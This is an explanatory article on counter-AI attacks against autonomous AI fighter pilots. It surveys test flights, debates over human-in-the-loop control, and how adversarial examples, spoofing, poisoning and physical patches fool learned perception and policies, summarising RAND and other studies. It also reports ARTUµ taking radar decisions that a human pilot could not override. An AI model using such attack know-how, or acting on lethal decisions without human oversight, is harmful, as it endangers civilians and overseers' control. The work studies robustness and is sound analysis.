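# Counter-AI techniques against AI pilots that fly without a human in the loop

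## What an AI pilot is and what flying without a human in the loop means

An AI pilot is software, at least partly learned from data or simulation, that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics. The term excludes ordinary autopilots, which hold a heading or follow a programmed route, and drones that a person steers by radio. Air forces want AI pilots mainly for uncrewed jets that would fly beside crewed fighters and take on some of their risk. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That December, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, said that AI pilots "flying solo will be vulnerable to counter-AI techniques", meaning measures that an opponent takes to make an AI system fail. Judging that claim requires knowing how such an aircraft turns what it senses into action,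 and what "solo" means.

### One decision, from sensor to control surface

An AI pilot closing on another aircraft goes through four steps to make its next turn. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes these steps for both human and machine pilots.

A fighter may carry a radar, a receiver that warns of other radars, a satellite navigation receiver and an infrared search-and-track sensor, which picks out warm objects against the sky. These sensors measure heat, echoes and timing, from which the aircraft must infer, for example, that an enemy fighter is ten miles away and turning left. An opponent can change all of these measurements without touching the aircraft's software, by offering a decoy, drowning out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it (jamming), or sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as true (spoofing).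 Sensors also err without interference. Search notes that warning receivers raise false alarms, that infrared cameras lose a target when the sky gives too little contrast, and that an aircraft without GPS falls back on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

Next, software reduces the sensor measurements to a short estimate of the situation, which covers positions, speeds, headings and perhaps the type of aircraft. Search estimates that the raw sensor data could run to megabits per second, while fewer than 100 numbers can describe the adversary. Every later step depends on those numbers. An opponent can attack this step with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, even though the sensor recorded the scene accurately. Sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that one can check another, makes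 this attack harder.

A miscalculation can destroy an aircraft even when no enemy is present. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after take-off. Its maker, General Atomics, blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the jet's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026).

In the third step, the policy chooses a manoeuvre. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the AI pilot observes to what it does. An opponent can exploit the policy without deception by flying in a way that it handles badly. The aircraft may then turn the wrong way even if its sensors are working and its estimates are right.

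The last step is the flight controls. The F-16's designers made the airframe unstable for agility, so a computer has to keep it flying, and a human pilot steers by sending commands to that computer through the stick. AI pilots have mostly worked through the same layer. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme they commanded stick, rudder and throttle, and Search cites earlier work suggesting that an AI pilot given direct control of the moving surfaces would probably fail. An opponent in the air can do little to attack this layer because its commands come from inside the aircraft. An attack before take-off, through the software supply chain or the hardware, is more plausible. The same route can reach the other three steps, and for a learned policy it includes poisoning, which means tampering with the training data or the training so that the finished model misbehaves.

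### How a policy learns, and what it does with something new

Engineers can write a policy by hand or have it imitate human pilots, but reinforcement learning is the method behind much recent work. The program tries actions, mostly at random to begin with, and a reward function gives it points for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. Training adjusts the network so as to raise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

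where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average, and most of what matters for security hides in it: the average runs over the situations that the simulator produces.

Search's training environment, Tunnel, is a small example of how a policy extrapolates. A simulated F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor four wingspans wide. Simulated range sensors report the distance to the walls, the policy moves the controls, and touching a wall ends the attempt. After enough attempts a policy may get through reliably, but it has only been trained with walls. If another aircraft appears in the corridor, the network will still produce a stick command, because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape. The policy is then extrapolating,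 which means that its command is a by-product of adjustments made for other situations and nothing in training made it sensible.

The usual remedy is more, and more varied, simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the company trained one AI pilot to evade missiles by running billions of simulated missions in hours, then tested it in a detailed F-16 simulator before any flight. Army Recognition reports that the software went on to fly more than a hundred test points on a real jet and that its simulated behaviour carried over consistently.

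That is good evidence that the simulator modeled the aerodynamics correctly, but weaker evidence that it modeled an enemy correctly. Air doesn't adapt to defeat the pilot, while an enemy has every reason to look for and create situations that the training left out. Even billions of simulated missions may all leave out the same situation if they rely on one set of assumptions about missiles and tactics.

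### What the attacker knows

How easily an opponent finds such a gap depends on what it knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including the numbers inside the network, so it can calculate which change to the input will push the output furthest in the direction it wants. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. A common approach is to build a substitute model, work out an attack against it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

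Real opponents will often fall between the white-box and black-box cases. An air force may know roughly what sensors a rival's jet carries and may have watched it fly, without having seen its code. It also gets few chances to experiment, since every experiment on a hostile aircraft is an engagement in which someone may be shot. Capturing an aircraft or stealing a copy of the software would bring it much closer to the white-box case.

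An attacker's knowledge of an AI pilot can also go out of date. Shield AI, a company that makes software for uncrewed jets, expects the US Air Force to eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. An attack computed against Monday's policy might fail on Tuesday, though the fast update channel would also need protection. A successful attack in a white-box experiment therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not whether an enemy could find it in time.

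### In the loop, on the loop, solo

A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. A solo AI pilot acts during a mission without a person approving or correcting its decisions.

Even specialist writing confuses these terms. In July 2026 an AI pilot flew a converted F-16 with a test pilot in the cockpit who could take over by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop". Smith (2026) calls the same flights "human-in-the-loop" in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*. DARPA's term fits the definitions above because the test pilot monitored the software and did not approve each turn.

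Labels such as "human in the loop" describe individual decisions better than whole aircraft. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by the American company Anduril, is an example. Air Data News reports that when it fired its first missile in July 2026, it ran through the launch sequence only after a human operator had authorised it, so there was a human in the loop for the shot. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight and the software on board worked out the manoeuvres, so no human approved each turn.

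An aircraft can also move between the three conditions in one mission. Suppose an uncrewed jet flies out with a controller watching, asks permission to engage, and then loses its radio link to jamming. If its designers let it carry on, it is solo until the link comes back. An opponent can therefore make an AI pilot solo, whatever its owner intended. The owner chooses what the aircraft may do in that interval, such as turning for home, defending itself, or continuing the attack.

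TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* reports that the US Air Force wants human operators at least on the loop for the foreseeable future, especially to authorise lethal attacks. The service does not currently present combat by AI pilots alone as its plan, but the article says the human role is expected to change as the software improves and operators come to trust it.

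### What had flown by December 2026

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has the longest public record. In September 2023 an AI pilot flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that a safety pilot rides on all of its test flights. TWZ notes that the Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data directly the whole time, so the AI pilot received its opponent's position and did not have to find it. The crewed jet could manoeuvre against the AI pilot within the rules of the test, but it could not hide or feed it false information. The dogfights therefore tested the policy and the flight controls in the chain above, but skipped the sensing and most of the estimating.

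In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of a fighter jet while AI software flew it, chasing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Copp (2024) reported on the flight from the base in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The flight is better evidence of official confidence in the software than of the software's robustness.

The sensing gap began to close in April 2026. In a test series called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, and its AI pilot used the pod's live data to intercept a real T-38 jet trainer 27 times in eight flights. Such a sensor emits no signal of its own, and radio jamming does not affect it. Lockheed Martin, which built the AI pilot, reported the 27 intercepts in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). It did not give the number of failed attempts,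 so a success rate cannot be calculated from the announcement, and it did not say whether the T-38 tried to get away. The AI pilot received targeting information from the pod, which suggests that the pod's own software had already done much of the estimating. HAVE HEAT shows that live infrared data can guide an AI pilot to a target, but it provides little evidence of how the AI pilot would perform against a target that is trying to spoil those data.

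A programme called VENOM is meant to extend this work beyond a single experimental jet by converting six more F-16s. An AI pilot first controlled one of them during the July 2026 flights with the cockpit switch, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA reported that the conversion had automated the jet's flight controls and sensors, but it mentioned no opponent and did not specify which sensor data the AI pilot used. James Valpiani, who was then running the programme for DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

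A Swedish trial may have come closer to a full test because it combined live sensors and a crewed opposing fighter in one flight, though the evidence is thin. In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab let Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing, control a Gripen E fighter with a human pilot on board. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range, meaning too far away to see. According to Fria Tider's *Gripen-plan flög med AI*, which relays Saab's account, Centaur used real-time sensor data to follow and attack its target, and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire in the simulated fight. Saab varied the speeds, the distances and the access to command-and-control support, but it is unclear how hard the Gripen D's pilot was trying to win.

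In November 2026 Saab announced that its own AI pilots had flown the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* gives no details of who was aboard, what the sensors supplied or how the opponent behaved. Taralej's *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция* notes that Saab had not published the number, dates or results of the flights.

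Unlike these aircraft, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) have no cockpit. They are jet-powered drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the nearest thing to a fleet of AI pilots that the United States has ordered. In June 2026 the service cleared two designs for production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (prototypes carry an extra Y). It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and has opened a separate competition for the software that will fly them, with plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, but it is hard to tell from its public statements how much of their present software is learned and how much engineers wrote by hand.

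The YFQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile in November, the same type the YFQ-44A had fired in July. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both aimed at a digital target. Neither aircraft therefore faced a real target that could evade or deceive it. The combat tasks in the October flight under the F-22 pilot were also simulated. On 26 October, several CCA flew as a group under Shield AI's software and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. UA.News notes that the company did not say how many aircraft took part.

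At the start of December, two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer of the unit preparing the aircraft for service, who expected the exercise to include the first live demonstration of a complete CCA operation. The Air Force has said it will release only limited details.

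NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, described a similar Navy test. Two uncrewed BQM-177A jets under software control defended patrol areas against simulated adversaries while out of sight of their remote operator.

### Has a solo AI pilot fought a real enemy?

The flights above were all tests or exercises, not combat, and in most of them the opponent was simulated or cooperating in some way. None of the published accounts describes an opponent using counter-AI techniques, as distinct from a human pilot trying to outfly the AI. A solo AI pilot could still have flown in combat, since air forces have reasons to keep such a mission secret, and American and Swedish test flights don't show what other countries have done in a war.

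Some claims of autonomous combat are about small attack drones that fly without a human only in the last seconds. A person can fly the drone most of the way and pick the target on a screen, then let software steer for the final approach, when jamming or the terrain may cut the radio link. An opponent may be able to make the drone lose its target with smoke, a decoy or a confusing background. But the software only has to keep one object in view and steer towards it. It does not decide whether to engage or break off, and it does not have to counter the tactics of an aircraft that is hunting it. We can therefore learn a good deal from combat experience with these drones about attacks on seeing and tracking, but much less about attacks on a policy's tactics.

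## Four views of how exposed a solo AI pilot is

No public combat record can settle how exposed a solo AI pilot is, so people argue from board games, experiments on surveillance software, the physics of radio and the laws of war. The four main views each concern a different failure. Roper worried about situations the software hadn't been trained for. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether attacks computed against a model are worth an enemy's trouble. Advocates of autonomy think the radio link to a human is more vulnerable than the AI pilot, and humanitarian and legal critics worry about the people a deceived machine might kill.

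### Roper: war has no fixed rules

Roper made his remark in the same week as a flight he considered a breakthrough. On 15 December 2020, a U-2 spy plane flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with a human pilot and an AI program called ARTUµ. According to the U.S. Air Force's official account, *AI Copilot*, the pilot flew the aircraft while ARTUµ ran the sensors and handled tactical navigation during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ needed the U-2's radar to find enemy missile launchers, and the pilot needed it to spot hostile aircraft.

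When those two uses of the radar conflicted, ARTUµ's choice was final and the pilot could not override it. Roper explained in a *Popular Mechanics* article, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Just Controlled a Military Plane For the First Time Ever*, that the software gave ARTUµ complete control of the radar but no access to other subsystems. ARTUµ was therefore solo only in deciding how to use the radar, while a human kept control of the flying.

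Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, reports that the Air Force developed ARTUµ from MuZero, an algorithm from the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself chess, Go and Atari video games without being given the rules. The Air Force turned the radar work into a game, with points for finding targets and a penalty when the simulated enemy shot the U-2 down, and ran more than half a million rounds of training. In the flight, ARTUµ faced another computer algorithm in a scenario that the Air Force had constructed in detail. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, told Breaking Defense that the announcement gave too little detail to show what limits the AI had worked under. The flight is evidence that a learned program can run a real sensor on a real aircraft, but it provides little evidence about whether an enemy could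 mislead that program.

Hitchens (2020), in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, reports the reasoning behind Roper's claim. Roper told reporters that current AI grew out of games with known rules, such as chess and Go, whereas wars are run by people, who do not always act logically. He said that turning war into a game that software could master would be exceptionally hard, and that the attempt would leave "so many opportunities to exploit AI's need to extrapolate rules".

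A chess program meets new positions in almost every game, but what it learned from old ones still applies because the rules never change. In an air war, the opponent can change the rules, and an AI pilot that learned the old ones will go on applying them. For example, a radar return that came from a fighter in every simulated mission may now come from a decoy, or a missile may reach farther than the simulator allowed.

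MuZero learned its games without being given the rules, but those rules stayed fixed, so enough play could reveal them. It is therefore not a counterexample to Roper's argument, which requires only that an enemy can change the rules after training ends.

Earlier that year Roper had explained why he thought surprises hurt software more than people. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) quotes him as saying that anything unseen forces an AI to make a choice, and that the AI, unlike a person, has no way to know that its choice is "shallow or forced". Many classifiers do behave like this. A typical image classifier divides 100 per cent among its labels, so if it has labels for ten kinds of aircraft, it still gives an eleventh kind one of those ten, sometimes with a high score. Roper's example was an image made by MIT researchers that any person would call an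 airliner but that leading software labelled a pig. Engineers can add an alarm for unusual inputs, but the alarm also has to recognise things it has never seen.

Roper still thought AI pilots were ready for many missions, provided that the aircraft were attritable, meaning cheap enough that the owner accepts losing some. Enemies would find countermeasures and shoot such drones down, but air forces would buy them to send where pilots and expensive aircraft should not go. In a crewed fighter, he wanted the AI to support a human who could take over when an enemy was attacking the software. He expected pilots to develop an instinct for when the AI was performing badly, much as they had for stealth.

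The argument for cheap aircraft depends on the price staying low. In CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a transcript of a public interview, the interviewer Gregory Allen recalled that an early programme for low-cost drones had aimed for about $3 million each. He then cited testimony by Frank Kendall that implied $25 million to $30 million for each Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Roper declined to judge the programme from outside, but he warned that such aircraft are no longer expendable if they become too expensive. An air force that pays eight to ten times the original target price has more reason to worry about an enemy fooling one of its aircraft.

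Four years after the ARTUµ flight, Roper still called AI "very dupable" and saw a reason to keep a human in the loop "at least for the next chapter of history". In the same interview he predicted that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting would eventually become too short for a human to take part in. His solution was faster learning. He expected each side to jam, spoof and camouflage itself against the other's AI, and each to retrain in response, perhaps minute by minute in the far future. For the present, he would have been glad to see the Pentagon produce new software in a day, but he doubted that it could match even the couple of weeks that such updates took in Ukraine. By then he ran Istari Digital and was working on ways to replace paper certification of aircraft with automated tests, so he had a commercial interest in faster certification.

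Roper based his forecast on the general nature of learned software and cited no trial in which an opponent had attacked an AI pilot. His comparison with board games fits war as a whole better than a single dogfight, where at least the aerodynamics stay fixed. People also extrapolate, and decoys exist because human pilots and radar operators fall for them. The word "vulnerable" doesn't specify how often an attack would work, what resources the attacker would need or whether a human would have done better.

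### RAND: fooling the model may not be worth the trouble

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) starts with what an attack requires of the attacker. The RAND team thought academic research exaggerated the danger to the Pentagon's AI systems, because researchers often invented attacks without asking whether an enemy could carry them out in the field. Thousands of papers had described ways to attack AI, and together they suggested that most of those systems were constantly at risk.

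They imagined American forces searching for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept communications. People could look at only a small part of the data, so AI would sift it and human analysts would check what the AI found. The enemy wanted the AI to miss the asset.

To attack the AI, the enemy first has to get an altered input to it. Changing the pixels after a camera has recorded them would require breaking into the American network, and an enemy who had managed that could do more destructive things there. That leaves changing what the camera sees, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that makes a model err. The patch has to work from whatever distance and angle, and in whatever light, the searching aircraft sees it. The enemy controls none of these, which is why patches that had worked on a computer worked only at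 low altitude in the team's outdoor trial.

Zhang and colleagues also treated the enemy's need to know something about the model as a serious obstacle. In their own test on a simple image classifier, however, an attacker who knew nothing about the model did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. The images were small and uniform, which may have made the uninformed attacker's job too easy. Even so, the result makes their argument about delivery look stronger than their argument about knowledge of the model.

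Even an attack that overcomes both obstacles may offer no advantage over older methods. A transmitter that inserts false objects into a radar image can fool the human analyst as well as the AI, so an enemy who has one gains nothing by limiting himself to patterns that fool only the AI. With intercepted speech, the team similarly found that ordinary static disrupted the software more than a carefully computed disturbance did. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implied.

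Attacks also tend to become less effective over time, because once the defender discovers one, engineers can train the model on examples of it. The team estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks. They compared the contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, in which the side that noticed a failure sooner and replaced its equipment faster gained the advantage. Noticing an attack is the hard part, because one that makes an AI overlook something leaves nothing on the screen to investigate. It would be harder still with a solo AI pilot, because no analyst checks its conclusions during the mission, and the evidence may be lost if an enemy deceives the aircraft and shoots it down.

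The RAND findings therefore apply only partly to air combat. The team studied hiding objects from surveillance. It left decoys for future work and did not study a policy choosing manoeuvres against an opponent. A surveillance system can often look at the same place again, while an AI pilot in a fight may have to act within seconds on its first estimate.

RAND's researchers were also comparing methods of attack. If ordinary decoys and jamming are cheaper and more effective than computed patterns, an enemy will use them instead. A solo aircraft could then be as exposed as Roper feared, even if the researchers were right about adversarial examples.

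A few months earlier, several members of the team, in Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), had put the danger more strongly. They wrote that a competent, well-resourced attacker with enough access to a machine learning system or its data could be expected to seriously degrade it. The two statements are compatible if access is hard to get. In *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms*, Singh (2025), a retired Indian air marshal, gives a reason to doubt that access will stay hard to get. Air forces expect to lose aircraft in war, and whoever recovers a drone that carries its AI model on board may get the model too. He wants such systems to be able to destroy themselves, either automatically or on command.

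### Advocates of autonomy: the radio link is the easier target

An enemy who wants to stop a remotely controlled aircraft doesn't need to understand a neural network. He can attack the radio link, and to do that he only has to be louder than the controller at the aircraft's receiver. The case for independence starts there, and geometry supports it. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the controller and the jammer have equally powerful transmitters and similar antennas,

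J/S = (d_c / d_j)²,

where J/S is the strength of the jamming relative to the controller's signal, d_c is the distance from the controller to the aircraft and d_j is the distance from the jammer to the aircraft. With the controller 200 kilometres away and the jammer 20 kilometres away, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger. Directional antennas and signals that change frequency can recover much of that disadvantage. But an aircraft flying into defended airspace is usually moving away from its controller and towards the jammers, so the problem grows as the mission becomes more dangerous.

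Remote control also takes people. Reim explained that the US Air Force wanted AI for its uncrewed wingmen partly because it hoped to overwhelm an enemy with more aircraft than remote pilots could control at once. Fortune (2024) reported that the service was planning for more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes. Speed is another reason to do without a person. Roper, like the advocates, expects decisions to become too fast for humans to take part.

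*Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020), a RAND study from before the ARTUµ flight, offers a more developed version of the idea. Hamilton and Ochmanek reasoned that outside disruption should not be able to stop a mesh of cheap drones that formed a closed system, because the mesh would not depend on the outside world. Their preliminary research also suggested that, if the drones and their launches were cheap enough, the owner could replace losses faster than the enemy could inflict them, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles.

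The word "closed" describes a drone's communications better than its sensing. A drone with no link to a controller still has to find its targets with sensors that an enemy can deceive. Drones that coordinate by radio also have links to protect, even if the shorter distances make those links harder to jam. If every drone runs the same software, a deception that works on one may work on the rest, which would weaken the protection of numbers.

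Advocates have a stronger argument, which is that owners cannot always choose whether their aircraft is supervised. If the software cannot cope alone when jamming cuts the link, an enemy needs only a jammer to put the aircraft in its weakest condition. Some ability to act independently therefore protects even an air force that prefers supervision. How much ability the aircraft needs depends on what the owner wants it to do after the link fails. Flying home demands far less than continuing an attack. Small attack drones that steer themselves through the last seconds of flight already have this protection, but for a much simpler task than air combat.

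Companies such as Shield AI and Helsing sell software that can take over work a human would otherwise do through the link, so they gain when an air force accepts the argument for independence from it. Their interest is a reason to want independent evidence that the software is harder to fool than the link was to jam, because physics cannot establish that part of the argument. Their interest has no bearing on the physics of jamming.

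### Humanitarian and legal critics: a deceived machine may attack the wrong people

Roper could accept that enemies would fool cheap drones because he was thinking about the loss of the drone. Humanitarian and legal critics worry about the people an armed drone might attack if someone fools it, and making the aircraft cheaper doesn't protect those people.

Singh, who writes as a military officer and not as a campaigner, says an autonomous weapon could mistake a platoon of soldiers for a herd of animals, its own side's convoy for enemy armour, or people gathered in a playground for armoured personnel carriers. The first error lets a target escape, while the other two kill the wrong people. RAND's study covered only errors in which the AI misses something, so its reassuring findings do not apply to the error that critics fear most.

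The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. That is possible only if someone can notice the mistake. From this point of view, a weapon running the software Roper describes, which cannot tell when its choice is forced, may continue an attack that the law requires it to stop.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that behaves consistently on a test range may become unpredictable when an enemy tries to deceive it, so an air force would have to show how it behaves both with and without enemy interference.

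Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, objected to the ARTUµ flight for reasons that do not depend on deception. He told Kahn that he saw "a lot of red flags". The Air Force had presented the exercise as reconnaissance, but the reconnaissance helped to select targets for a missile strike, and Sharkey thought it only a small step from there to software that directs lethal action. He also argued that operating at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. An Air Force spokesman said that the service had deliberately left out the override to provoke thought and learning in a test, an explanation Sharkey called disingenuous.

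Campaigners often argue both that an AI pilot could be deceived and that a person must decide whether to kill. Only the first argument depends on how exposed the aircraft is, and better software could, in principle, remove that concern. A critic who holds the second view would object even to an AI pilot that nobody could fool.

Governments had not accepted a ban when ARTUµ flew. Kahn reported that United Nations talks had stalled and that the United States, Britain, China and Russia all opposed one. He also found that DeepMind, whose published algorithm the Air Force had used, had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons. The company said it had played no part in the project and had learned of it from the press. Such a pledge evidently does little to control how others use a method once it is public.

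Military advocates can reply that jamming may leave no way to ask a person for permission. Critics answer that an aircraft without permission should not fire. An air force would have to forgo some attacks, but the aircraft could still navigate, evade missiles and return home alone. In public tests the US Air Force has kept close to this arrangement, with a human authorising the YFQ-44A's missile shot in July 2026. The main dispute is whether an air force would keep that rule in a war in which the enemy jams the link whenever a shot is due.

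A harder problem for the critics is that the operator may see only what the deceived sensors show. Singh warns that decisions made through a compromised system can be catastrophic with or without a human in the loop. An operator who approves an attack based on a false picture has followed the rule without preventing the mistake. The rule protects civilians only if the operator can check the target independently, or has enough time and experience to become suspicious.

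### The facts on which the views part

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Roper expects unfamiliar inputs to produce bad choices, while RAND's researchers expect computed patterns to fail in the field, so the first thing to test is how often an opponent can fool an aircraft's sensors under realistic conditions. Decoys matter more in these tests than hidden objects, because the RAND team left decoys out and the critics' worst case depends on them. The advocates' case also depends on how well the aircraft handles false signals. Cutting the link to a controller removes one opening for an enemy, but the aircraft may still depend on satellite navigation and radar. False signals could mislead it, whereas jamming would only deprive it of information.

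Instead of attacking the sensors, an enemy might look for a way of flying that the AI pilot handles badly. Roper's point about extrapolation implies that such weaknesses exist, but leaves open whether an opponent could find one without thousands of practice fights and whether it would remain after the next software update. RAND is relatively unworried about adversarial examples partly because it is difficult to learn about the model, so theft, capture and tampering before take-off are also part of the dispute.

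Roper and the critics both want a human involved, but for different jobs. Roper wants a pilot in the same aircraft to sense when the AI is going wrong, while the critics want an operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, to judge whether an attack is lawful. Evidence that people do one job well would not show that they do the other well. Advocates of autonomy doubt that the distant operator will have a working link or enough time to do either.

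How much robustness is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. An air force might tolerate a decoy that wastes one cheap drone in ten, but nobody would accept that rate if each failure sent a missile into a crowd. Once an air force sets a standard, it has to show that an AI pilot meets it. Roper wanted a process for certifying AI like the one for human pilots, and in 2020 the Air Force was considering whether to let hackers attack ARTUµ at a conference, according to Hitchens. Reim reported that same year that the Pentagon feared serious vulnerabilities it did not yet know about, and a test can easily miss a weakness that nobody has thought to look for.

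## Can an opponent fool what the aircraft sees?

Researchers have used printed patterns and umbrellas to fool the cameras of small drones, and written signs to fool robots' vision software. Most of these attacks worked at distances of up to a few tens of metres, whereas a fighter may need to identify its opponent from ten kilometres away. The reason each attack works determines whether it would also work at that distance.

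### Why a tiny change can move a score a long way

Suppose a simple detector has to decide whether a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains a fighter. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀.

A positive score s means "fighter". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the signs can darken each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brighten each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2. A picture that scored +1 now scores −1 and is no longer classified as a fighter. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice.

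Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half raise the score and half lower it. The typical size of a sum of n such changes grows only with √n, which here gives 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A detector could therefore run for years without failing in a simulator that adds random sensor errors of this strength, even though an attacker could defeat it at once.

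A neural network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but for small changes δ it behaves much like one:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇s(x) is a list of how quickly the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Engineers use gradients to adjust a network's weights during training. An attacker uses the same calculus to adjust the picture instead. The simplest method changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

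Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the network, but attacks computed on a substitute often work on the original too, because networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker uses a substitute. They tested a small network that sorted pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories and got 73 per cent of unaltered pictures right. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. An attacker who had the training pictures but guessed the wrong network design cut it to 16 per cent, and one who had neither the pictures nor the right design cut it to 18 per cent. Blurring this last attacker's own training pictures, to imitate a different camera, raised the figure only to 20 per cent.

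Secrecy therefore gained the defender about ten percentage points, which would help little in an operation. But the attackers could alter every pixel directly, so the test did not measure how hard it would be to place a pattern in front of a camera.

### What distance and angle take away

An adversarial patch is physically possible because it changes only one small area of the picture. The attacker can change that area as strongly as the printer allows. Since he can't control how the aircraft views the patch, he looks for the pattern that gives the lowest average score over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions.

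That averaging weakens the pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested attacks on software that labels every pixel of a simulated aerial image as vehicle or background. When the researchers fitted a pattern to one picture at a time, the software missed 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the area the pattern covered. With a single pattern for all vehicles and views, it missed 6.5 per cent, or 3 per cent once the pattern was restricted to what a printer could reproduce. This comparison used only 24 pictures and one model, but it suggests that the need to work from every view weakened the attack far more than the limits of printing did. That need matters in a turning fight, where an aircraft shows its opponent a new view every second.

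Zhang and colleagues also found that patches worked much less well outdoors than on a computer. They drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with patches on the vehicle or on the ground beside its route. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they attacked. In computer tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they only made the detectors' outline of the Jeep less accurate, and above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, they had no effect. The Jeep was hard to recognize even without patches, because two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes and one often mistook it for a building.

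The team concluded that hiding something from high-flying surveillance might take a patch the size of a football field. They calculated that at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames look almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the time between detections could be much longer.

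Newer tests confirm that distance matters, but the size of the effect varies between them. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a printed decal defeated the pixel-labelling software in 69 per cent of cases at a height of 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports much stronger effects on real cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60. With a patch on the roof, the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level in the street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in the car park. Patches on the ground around the car had worked best in digital tests but did worse than roof patches in the street.

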